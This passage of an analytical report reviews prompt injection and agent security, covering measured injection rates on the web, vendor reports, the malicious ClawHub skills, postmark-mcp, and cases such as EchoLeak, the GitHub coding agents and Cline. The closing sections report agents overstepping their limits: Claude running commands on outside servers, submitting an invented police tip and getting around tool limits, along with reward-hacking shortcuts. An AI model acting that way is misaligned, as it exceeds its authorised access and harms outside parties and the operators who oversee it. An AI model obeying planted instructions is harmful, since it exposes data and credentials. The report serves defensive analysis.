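| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models did worst, following 8 per cent of the plain-text injections. The other groups followed between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between the forms to the clues each one preserves. A model reading the page's code can see that a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of zero, whereas plain text puts the same sentence among the ordinary paragraphs. This explanation is plausible, but the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some inputs were too long for some models to process. The snapshot is a better comparison because few of those runs failed. However, it may have left out some hidden sentences, and in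 those cases the model had nothing to resist.

In six runs, the model warned about the injected instruction but carried it out anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates are lower than many from constructed tests, where attackers select and refine their wording. Most of the text in this sample is static, and much of it looks like a protest or a joke.

### Eight pages in a million

Only the Common Crawl part can give a rate, because everything from Censys and Shodan already matched the search phrases. It contained 9,676 pages with confirmed injections:

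9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008,

or about eight pages per million. An agent that opened 10,000 random pages a month from this archive would meet one about once a year. If it followed 3.9 per cent of the injections it met, it would follow one about every 26 years. The result would usually be a spoiled summary. Injections meant to steal data were on only ten pages in the whole dataset. Even if all ten were in the Common Crawl part, that would be one page in 120 million.

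A company can't treat the figure of eight per million as its own risk. The figure is a minimum, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, disguised characters, text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show planted text only to AI agents. If the search found only one in ten injected pages, the agent in the example would encounter one every five or six weeks. Nobody knows what share the search actually found. It also could not have found false statements that contain no instruction, such as an invented approval.

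Agents also don't open pages at random, and the 9,676 pages were on 285 hosts, an average of 34 each. An agent that checks the same supplier's portal every morning will therefore meet an injection daily or not at all. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most visited domains, which should help an agent that relies on well-known sites. However, job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even among some of the more popular domains.

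The 26-year figure also relies on the assumption that an agent with tools behaves like a model writing a summary. The trials measured whether planted text changed what the model wrote, not whether it would lead an agent to make a payment. A real agent might resist planted text better, because a strange request can stand out in the middle of a task, or worse, because a long task gives the text more chances to influence it.

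The average is least informative about a targeted attacker. Someone who wants to defraud the invoice agent can email an invoice to the accounts department instead of planting text on a random page and waiting for a visit. The agent will almost certainly read the invoice, however rare planted text is on the public web. Someone who knows that an agent researches suppliers before approving them can publish a page about a supplier that few other sites mention. A count of web pages therefore measures what an agent encounters in ordinary browsing, and a company with a public email address has to assume a much higher rate of planted text in its mailbox.

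### What Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint found

Three companies published their own observations in the spring of 2026. In an April post, Google describes searching several Common Crawl editions for known phrases, using its Gemini model to judge whether each was out of place, and then checking the results by hand. It found pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, including one that lured them to a page that never finished loading. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, but no sign of widespread use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

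Google's report of a 32 per cent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026 attracted attention, but Google gives no counts. Chance alone could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300 if the cases were unrelated. Cases on the web are often related, because one operator can put the same text on every page of a site. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, a single template appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Google also doesn't mention adjusting for the size of the editions, which vary between two and three billion pages. The rise is a reason to repeat the search, but not yet good evidence of a trend.

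*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring data. Its examples look more criminal than Google's. The main one is a page advertising scam "military glasses", which contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or take out a subscription. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

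The most common attacker aim in Unit 42's post was irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 per cent and getting past content moderation at 9.5 per cent. The post gives no total, so the number of cases behind each percentage is unknown. It also gives two figures for the share of injections hidden in HTML attributes, 19.8 per cent in the text and 18.6 per cent in the chart.

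*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security company, describes ten live sites that the company's systems flagged for containing set phrases. One page contained a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. That site is also on Unit 42's list, so the two reports are not fully independent. Sewani concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the ten examples show only the text on the pages, not an agent obeying it.

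The reports also classify similar text in different ways. One of Sewani's ten sites has a hidden notice saying that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page. Sewani classes it as a denial-of-service attack, while Khodayari and colleagues count copyright notices of this kind as defensive. Unit 42 rates an instruction to delete a database as critical because it bases the rating on the harm an agent would cause by obeying. Google found similar commands, thought them unlikely to work, and attributed most of what it saw to website authors running experiments or pranks. Severity ratings like Unit 42's can help a company decide which permissions to remove, but they don't show how many serious attackers there are.

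The findings also differ on visibility. Unit 42 found 37.8 per cent of its injections in visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 of their 15,387 as visible. Much of the gap may come from the headers, which make up half of the larger collection. Unit 42 may also have classified text by how its author wrote it into the page rather than by loading the page in a browser. A company that filters out hidden text would catch most of what Khodayari and colleagues found but miss more than a third of Unit 42's cases.

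| Source | Where it looked | Quantity reported | Evidence that an agent or model obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | 81 of 5,200 summaries in their own trials |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | 32% rise in malicious cases, no counts | None |
| Unit 42 | Its company's monitoring data | Detailed cases, and shares without a total | None |
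| Sewani | Sites flagged by Forcepoint's systems | Ten sites | None |

The same wording recurs across sites, and Sewani infers from this that attackers are using organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but no evidence of coordination. People copying a joke or a protest from one another would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

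Unit 42 begins its post by asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. This request is itself an instruction in outside content, and an agent would be right to respect it. A filter that removed every sentence addressed to an AI system would also delete this warning.

### How tools and skills enter the context

A web page affects an agent only if the agent opens it, but a tool stays connected across tasks. The tool's operator can also change what it puts into the context, as in Microsoft's example of the bank-checking service.

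Many agents also use skills, which are downloadable packages that usually contain written instructions for a task and sometimes include scripts for the agent to run. The harness shows the model a short summary of each installed skill, and the model loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. If someone installs a skill for reconciling invoices, the agent is supposed to follow the instructions the skill's author wrote.

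Malicious skills bypass one of the protections researchers have tried to build, which is training models to ignore instructions in documents. The model is meant to follow a skill, because the user installed it as a source of instructions. In a separate analysis, Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and stored passwords without exploiting a software flaw.

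Skills and MCP servers can also contain ordinary malicious code, which runs regardless of the model's assessment. The model receives only the text that the code returns, so there may be no planted instruction to detect, and even a perfectly robust model would not stop the attack.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and classed 341 (12 per cent) as malicious. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or a little under 8 per cent.

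The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, while their share of the total had fallen. Koi had given ClawHub a list of the malicious skills to remove, and Koi's update doesn't make clear whether the 824 include any already removed. If they do, malicious skills made up less than 8 per cent of those still available.

Koi attributes 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to what appears to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers had uploaded dozens of near-identical copies under slightly different names, including cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and 29 imitations of ClawHub's own software. Seventeen skills claimed to connect an agent to Google's office programs, which would interest businesses more than cryptocurrency tools would. The number of listings therefore reflects how much the attackers uploaded, not how many people installed the skills, and Koi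 does not give a number of victims.

In the main campaign, the skills' documentation listed a separate program as a requirement, and that program was malware. On Apple computers it was a known password stealer that also takes browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Koi, users followed the installation steps themselves, so the deception would have worked on someone who had never used an AI agent. Through the registry, the attackers reached people who were used to installing things on an agent's behalf.

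Three of the other six skills used a similar fake program. Two were working search tools for a betting market, but a line deep in their code gave the attacker control of the computer during a normal search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's configuration file, which contains its credentials. Someone who tested the search tools or the weather tool by using them would have seen them work.

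Estimates of the share of malicious skills differ. Unit 42 cites a report by the security company Bitdefender that about 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks had malicious content. Koi's first figure is 12 per cent for the entire registry, which Bitdefender's sample may not represent. Bitdefender and Koi both sell protection against such software. The figures also come from a new and lightly policed registry, so they are weak evidence about skills that a company has reviewed itself.

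### An email tool that turned malicious

The postmark-mcp case shows what a single update can do. Companies use Postmark to send email, and postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents use the service. An independent developer had published it on npm, a large public registry of software packages. Paubox reports that Postmark said it had no connection with the package. According to Koi, the developer copied the code from Postmark's official project and used the same name.

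The events fit into less than two weeks of September 2025:

1. For fifteen versions, the tool did what it was supposed to do, and developers recommended it to one another.
2. On 17 September the developer released version 1.0.16, a date given by ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. One new line of code added a hidden copy of every outgoing email, addressed to the developer's own server.
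3. On 25 September Koi published its findings, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports.
4. The next day a public database of malicious packages listed the version. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that it sent out email data by blind copy.

The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but that did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

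Suppose the invoice agent used this tool to email a payment confirmation to a supplier. The model would call the tool with the right text and address, and the server would then add the hidden recipient and report success. The extra address would never appear in the agent's context, and a monitor that compared the tool call with a written policy would approve it. The company could catch the copy only outside the agent, for example with a rule on outgoing mail or a search of the mail logs, which Koi recommends.

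Reviewing the tool once would not have helped either, unless the company kept using the version it had reviewed. Song and colleagues' method might have flagged the new line, since the code was public. A customer usually can't refuse an update to a tool that runs on its operator's servers.

The number of stolen emails is unknown. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 a day, which it calls a guess. It reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth of these were in active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The estimate is probably too high, at least for the first days, because anyone still using an earlier version lost nothing. ThaiCERT reports only about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 every week over a longer period.

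Koi describes the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. One case proves that attacks through MCP servers can work, but it isn't enough to estimate what proportion of these servers are malicious.

### A rating of 100 agents

Some agents expose far more than others, and counts of hostile pages and tools do not measure this difference. In June 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rated 100 commercial and public agents on how much they expose. The security company Adversa AI leads the project, known as AIRQ, with contributors from standards bodies and other companies. The raters scored each agent in its default configuration, using vendors' documentation, published vulnerabilities and outside research. Adversa AI states on the project's home page that the rating is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit.

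Adversa AI's publicly available *AIRQ Introduction* defines three scores. Attack surface (*A*, from 1 to 10) measures how easily an attacker could compromise the agent. Blast radius (*B*, from 1 to 10) measures what a compromised agent could damage. Blast radius is closer to what OpenAI calls reachable surface, because it mostly describes the agent's powers before its defences limit them. Defence controls (*D*, from 0 to 15) adds up five kinds of protection. Agents with *A* of at least 5 and *D* of at least 7 count as both capable and well defended, and 11 per cent of agents met both thresholds. Another 33 per cent scored at least 7 on *D* but had a smaller attack surface. The largest group, 40 per cent, combined a large attack surface with weak defences, and the last 16 per cent scored low on both.

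The overall AIRQ score is easy to misread. It is

*B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) ÷ (*A* + 5).

If *D* is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is *B*. Two agents with *D* = 7 would therefore score 2 and 8 if the first could do little damage (*B* = 2) and the second a great deal (*B* = 8). In Adversa AI's reading guide, a score below 3 means critical risk and a score of 6 or more means minimal risk, so the less dangerous agent gets the worse label. This happens because the score is designed to reward capability that comes with adequate protection. For a buyer who only wants to avoid harm, the three parts are a better guide than the overall score.

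A published vulnerability raises an agent's attack-surface score, so the agents that researchers have studied most tend to look worst. Neelou and colleagues recognise this and advise readers to treat an agent with no published vulnerabilities as unexamined. Their finding that running tools explains 76 per cent of the variation in blast radius partly results from how they calculate the blast-radius score, which includes the ability to run code as a factor.

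Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) used its headline to present the 11 per cent as the share of agents that can withstand a single hostile document, but AIRQ didn't give any agent a document to read. The headline also treats the 33 per cent of agents with strong defences and a smaller attack surface as failures, though they are probably the safer choice for many companies. Neelou and colleagues encouraged this misreading by writing that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. They inferred this from the agents' features, because nearly all the agents combine the three things Willison warns against combining.

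The rating is more useful as a survey of what vendors disclose. Public research, inspectable code or documented compliance supported only 17 per cent of the points the agents received for their defences. The rest depended on vendors' descriptions of their own products or on inference from the design. The protections that limit damage most directly, such as isolating the agent from the rest of a computer, were among the hardest to verify. Some of these may work well, but a customer would have to test them or ask the vendor for evidence before relying on them.

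## Reported attacks on enterprise agents through outside content

Counts of planted text show only what agents may read. Case reports about commercial products provide some evidence of whether anyone has lost anything as a result. Some cases are demonstrations, in which researchers steered an agent themselves and told the vendor. In others, someone aimed content at other people's agents, but nobody has shown that it did any harm. The most serious cases are confirmed losses, in which an outsider took or changed something that belonged to someone else.

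### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and documents they can access and adding relevant passages to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal company data with a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or take any other specific action.

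The email was the outside content, and Copilot had the employee's access to the connected Microsoft 365 services. Once the email was in Copilot's context, an attacker could make Copilot send out any other data in that context. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the email got past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. This attack on a widely used product is similar to the attacks on filters that Nasr and colleagues carried out in the laboratory.

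Microsoft finished patching the Copilot flaw in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. The flaw, catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which measures how serious an attack would be, not how likely. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything.

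Copilot follows strict permission rules, and EchoLeak worked without Copilot opening anything the employee couldn't open. The Aim Labs researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected that an "underprivileged email" could affect how Copilot handled privileged data. Removing Copilot's access to private documents would have prevented the theft, but also removed the reason for using Copilot. The company needed to control what data could leave once a stranger's text and private data were in the same context.

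### Three coding agents steered through GitHub

On a public GitHub project, anyone with an account can usually file an issue, such as a bug report, or propose a change to the code, known as a pull request. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start an agent whenever this happens. Security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, used such text to steer agents from three vendors. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings, which Guan published in 2026:

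| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Anthropic | Google | GitHub, owned by Microsoft |
| Outside content | Title of a pull request | Title and comments of an issue | Comment in an issue, hidden from human readers |
| Permissions | Running commands in an environment that held credentials | Posting comments, with its own access key within reach | Running commands, with secrets within reach |
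| What the agent did | Published credentials in its review or in a log | Published its access key in a comment | Collected secrets and got past a network firewall |
| Action by the victim | None | None | Assigning the issue to Copilot |
| Reward to the researchers | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Response | Blocked one command | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | Called it a known limitation of the design |

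An attacker who obtained a project's credentials from an agent this way, such as a GitHub token, could have done anything those credentials allowed, just as if they had stolen them through a conventional software flaw.

The fixes left most of the agents' permissions in place. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one command instead of limiting the agent to the tools a security review needs. He believes the attack still works in principle with different text, but he hadn't tried a full bypass after the fix. Google's added warnings are a weak remedy, since Nasr and colleagues defeated similar defences in the laboratory.

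### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, the software registry. On 21 December 2025 it added a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort issues filed on its GitHub project. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that any GitHub user could open an issue, and that the agent that read it could run commands.

The issue-sorting agent's formal permissions let it read Cline's code, but not change it, and write to issues. It also shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. That job had the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so someone who controlled the agent could then reach those credentials.

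Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and started replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page Cline checked showed no active tokens.

On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a new version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry Koi audited. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a figure of about 4,000 downloads, which may overstate the number of affected developers.

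An intruder used a Cline publishing token to send Cline's users OpenClaw, a program they hadn't asked for. Cline rates the effect on users as low, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and nobody accessed user data. The blog post that LWN quotes, however, stresses that OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the computer. The harm was small mostly because the intruder chose to publish OpenClaw, when they could have used the same token to send a password stealer.

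Cline confirms that an outsider used an exposed token, but the evidence for how the outsider got it is weaker. Cline describes the flaw in its issue-sorting agent but doesn't trace the intruder's steps from that flaw to the token. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, the intruder "reportedly" exploited prompt injection and the shared cache. Khan had also found signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs, which fits that account.

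Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using the shared cache for jobs with publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a recorded build. In its post-mortem, Cline described the original arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

Anthropic had received Guan's report about a similar arrangement in October 2025, about two months before Cline introduced its agent. A public warning about the tool in Guan's report might not have changed Cline's decision, because Cline was using a different Anthropic tool. But it would have shown Cline's developers that an issue or pull request could steer an agent with access to commands and secrets.

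### Attempts in use and criminal interest

Prompt injection attempts can come from large, legitimate companies. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop sending them. Many of the website operators in Khodayari and colleagues' count had a similar motive. If a company's agent complied with such a prompt, the sender's motive would make little difference to the exposure of the company's data.

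Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them. 404 Media reports in *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* that the malware would steal developers' credentials when they opened the code in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The attack targeted users of AI agents but, as with the malicious skills on ClawHub, it isn't clear that it steered an agent.

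A third attempt was a scam advertisement, reported by Unit 42, that carried hidden text aimed at AI ad reviewers. The email security company Proofpoint cites it in *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) as a concrete example from real use, but notes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers.

Proofpoint found sellers on criminal forums advertising tools that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool is especially relevant to office agents because some calendars add invitations before the employee accepts them, and an agent may read one while summarizing the day's schedule. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs.

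The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they do not show that buyers have succeeded. Proofpoint suggests that most criminals have had little reason to switch because deceiving people still works well. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported the same development in August, but it drew on Proofpoint's research, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

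### Which security principles failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on commercial agents and marks which of five security principles each one violated. The paper calls them real-world attacks because they worked on real products, but all eleven are demonstrations. Its summary table and its descriptions of the cases don't quite agree:

| Principle | Failures in the summary table | Failures in the descriptions | Example |
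|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app kept sending a user's conversations to an attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 | The coding agent Devin exposed its files to the internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 | Microsoft Copilot searched private data without a check on each step |
| Protection of the security controls from tampering | 2 | 3 | The coding agent Amp changed its own settings to permit new commands |
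| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 | A web page led a computer-operating agent to run a harmful command |

Information flow failed most often on either count, followed by least privilege. The perfect score for information flow is partly due to how the paper defines the principle, which covers both secrets that leave a system and instructions that an agent accepts from an unknown source. Every successful indirect prompt injection violates the second part of that definition.

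The result for least privilege is more informative, because permissions could have been narrower in many of these cases. For example, Devin's tool for sharing a test server could expose any port, including one that gave access to all its files. But least privilege wouldn't have solved every case. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites through a browser, was meant to work on sites where the user was logged in, and it copied personal details from one of them into an attacker's page.

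The figures for human error look low. The attack on the code editor Cursor worked only if a developer had switched off approval for certain actions. In another case, Claude Code's developers had required approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted one. The paper classifies neither case as a failure to allow for human error, although its definition includes mistakes by users and developers. Other reviewers could reasonably fill in the table differently.

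### How many cases fall in each group

Other demonstrations from 2026 bring the total to 21. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions two from January. One steered Google's Gemini through calendar invitations, and the other took over users' sessions in Microsoft Copilot. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory.

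| Group | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher demonstrations | 21 | EchoLeak; Guan's three coding agents; the eleven attacks in the systems paper; two from January 2026; four from July 2026 |
| Attempts seen in use | 3 | Alibaba Cloud's prompts; the scam advertisement; the malware in Microsoft's repositories |
| Confirmed losses | 1 | The unauthorised Cline release |

The number of attempts falls to two if the Microsoft malware is excluded because it may not have steered an agent. The table omits malicious tools whose own code did the damage. It also omits the planted instructions that researchers counted on web pages. Few of those instructions were meant to steal anything.

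A second loss would be more relevant to an invoice agent, but the public account has too little detail to count it. The Next Web describes attackers who altered a procurement agent's memory so that it treated its purchase approval limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000. The agent reportedly approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. If the story is true, a purchasing system that enforced the $10,000 limit itself would have rejected any order above it, regardless of what was in the agent's memory.

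More general reports of attacks can't be added to the count either. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a September report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and includes prompt injection and weak access controls among the weaknesses attackers exploit. This suggests investigators are seeing such attacks, but it doesn't identify another victim whose loss can be examined.

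### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

A much larger theft took place in August 2025 without anyone manipulating an AI model. Salesloft, a sales-software company, makes Drift, an AI chat service for companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, and Drift held access tokens for those connections.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August to export customers' Salesforce records, which they then searched for passwords and cloud credentials. The team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

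Comparing this theft with the other cases helps to separate the role of context from the role of permissions. For each case, one can ask what would have happened if the model had ignored every planted instruction, or if the product had held fewer permissions:

| Case | If the model had ignored planted instructions | If permissions had been narrower |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No theft possible by this route | Less data at risk, but a less useful assistant |
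| Guan's coding agents | No credentials exposed | No credentials exposed, if the agents couldn't reach any |
| Cline | Probably no stolen token | No route to the token, if the release job had been fully separate |
| Salesloft Drift | No difference | Less data stolen from each customer |

Permissions affected the possible damage in all four cases, and context mattered in three. This supports fixing permissions first, because narrower permissions also help against an attacker who never sends the model anything. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, goes further, arguing that the model is rarely the weak point. That fits Drift but understates the model's part in the other three cases, where resistance to planted text would have blocked the reported attack route.

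An agent that reads untrusted content can let many more people exploit the permissions a company has already granted. The Drift attackers had to break into a software company first, whereas an attacker could target Copilot with an email or Cline's agent with a GitHub account.

The Drift break-in affected more than 700 organisations because one supplier held tokens for many customers. Prompt injection has one confirmed loss, but an attacker who steered a supplier's agent into revealing the same tokens could have caused the same damage. The two counts therefore don't measure the relative danger of stolen tokens and prompt injection.

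### What case reports leave out

Reported attacks depend on which products researchers choose to examine. Ten of the eleven attacks in the systems paper come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which one of the paper's authors lists as an affiliation. About half involve coding agents, which researchers can easily obtain and test. None involves an agent that pays invoices, more likely because companies run such agents internally with private data, giving outsiders little chance to test them, than because the agents are safer.

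A researcher can also publish one successful attack without saying how many attempts failed. The twenty-one demonstrations therefore show that many products had exploitable flaws, but not how often an attack on a typical agent would work. The single confirmed loss doesn't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many agents faced similar attacks or how many victims noticed.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan but didn't publish security advisories or assign CVE numbers. Vulnerability scanners rely on such entries, so customers who kept an older version might never learn of the problem. Anthropic had raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that the attack could expose GitHub tokens, but it only updated a section of its documentation. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the Copilot flaw, then paid for the report in March 2026.

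Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak for every customer when it received a CVE number. The flaws in the GitHub agents had no CVE numbers, even though customers using older versions might have needed to act. The Next Web attributes the missing numbers to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents, whose fixes are often partial. But vendors can use the existing CVE system. The Claude Code attack in the systems paper, which exploited the command that needed no approval, has a CVE number.

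Even a victim may not recognise an attack, because the agent uses valid credentials to do things it often does. If someone had used EchoLeak, parts of the record could have looked like Copilot answering an employee's question. RK notes that many teams don't log an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to reconstruct what it did and why. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is useful evidence, but outsiders can't tell how reliably Microsoft could have detected a theft from its records.

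Cline could investigate more thoroughly because it could compare its releases with its source code or its records of authorised builds. It checked every release across four distribution channels from the 58 days between the agent's introduction and the unauthorised release. A company investigating its invoice agent needs a similar reference, such as a record of which document supplied each account number.

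## Incidents in which agents acted unexpectedly without an attacker

An agent can also delete records, spend money or send out false information when nobody has planted anything in its context. The subscription renewal was a hypothetical example, but there have been real cases since 2025, including several on government websites.

### Why honest inputs can lead to unexpected actions

A model samples its output, so the same agent can handle the same invoice differently from one run to the next. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of a report by Anthropic, explains that the company therefore runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times to get a reliable average score and bring out rare behaviour. If an agent does something unwanted in one run in a thousand, a company that tries it out ten times has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the problem.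 After 3,000 independent runs, the chance is 95 per cent. A busy accounts department may reach 3,000 runs soon after deploying the agent, so its staff could easily be the first to see the behaviour.

Requests also leave out a lot. "Clear the backlog of unpaid invoices" doesn't specify whether the agent may dispute an invoice, ask a supplier for a discount or write off an old debt. The agent might ask, or it might proceed with the interpretation that seems most plausible.

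The number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of tools. An agent with ten tools can call them in 100,000 different sequences over five steps, not counting variations in recipients, amounts and file names. Most of those sequences make no sense and the model would almost never produce them, but there are still too many sensible ones to test individually.

In a long task, an early error can also affect every later step. Suppose an agent reads "1.200" on a German invoice as 1.2 euros, when the full stop separates the thousands. It finds that the amount doesn't match the purchase order, writes to the supplier about the discrepancy, and notes in the vendor record that this supplier makes billing mistakes. Each step is reasonable given what is already in the context. If an agent makes such a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, independently, the chance of at least one in 50 steps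 is about 39 per cent. This overstates the risk of a wrong final result, because agents notice some of their mistakes, for instance when a tool returns an error. They are less likely to notice a mistake once it is in a stored record, or in another agent's summary like those in Naik and colleagues' experiments.

### Misunderstandings, shortcuts and plain errors

An agent misunderstands a task when the request is ambiguous and it acts on a reading the user didn't intend. It takes a shortcut when it does what the task literally asks in a way that defeats the purpose or breaks a limit. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue invoices could change their due dates. An agent can also make a plain error, such as misreading an amount, even when the request is clear and no limit blocks the task.

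Misunderstandings, misread data and shortcuts call for different remedies. A clearer request can prevent a misunderstanding, and a check against the purchase order can catch a misread amount. Neither does much about shortcuts, because the agent may have learned them in training. Models acquire many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts at a task. If the program also rewards an attempt that exploits a loophole, the model learns to exploit loopholes and may look for them in other tasks. Park notes that Anthropic looks for this "reward hacking" during training and filters it out, but still relies on later tests to see how a model behaves on unfamiliar tasks.

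In a risk document, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers, has shown a willingness to take misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks". Anthropic doesn't think this significantly raises the risk of serious harm. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent emails without permission and took risky actions in coding tasks.

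### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

The fullest account of such behaviour is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Anthropic had been reviewing transcripts, which record what a model read and did, since July. According to Park, Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection, moved on to tests that were deliberately given web access, and then searched for milder cases. It has since extended the search to its employees' use of Claude and to training environments with internet access.

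Anthropic sorts the actions into four categories, all of which affected people or organisations outside the company. The models and settings below come from Park's summary:

| What Claude did | Models | Example | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on someone else's server | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Ran a calculation on a university's server during a scientific analysis | Three public tests and an internal one |
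| Submitted a sensitive form | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | Sent an invented tip to a police website | Two public tests and internal use |
| Reached data that required a token or a fee | Mythos 5 | Took data from a local government's map site | A public test and internal use |
| Got around a limit in its web-reading tool | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | Opened pages the tool would otherwise have refused | Internal use first; the operator of an outside service also reported it |

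In the cases Anthropic describes in detail, the agents' tasks were web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, which companies also use agents for. None of these cases began with a request to attack anything.

Most of the cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". These are shortcuts more than misunderstandings, and the user may even receive exactly what they asked for. If Claude produces a correct analysis by running commands on a university's server without permission, someone who checks only the analysis will find nothing wrong. A company has to monitor the agent's actions as well as its results to notice this kind of failure.

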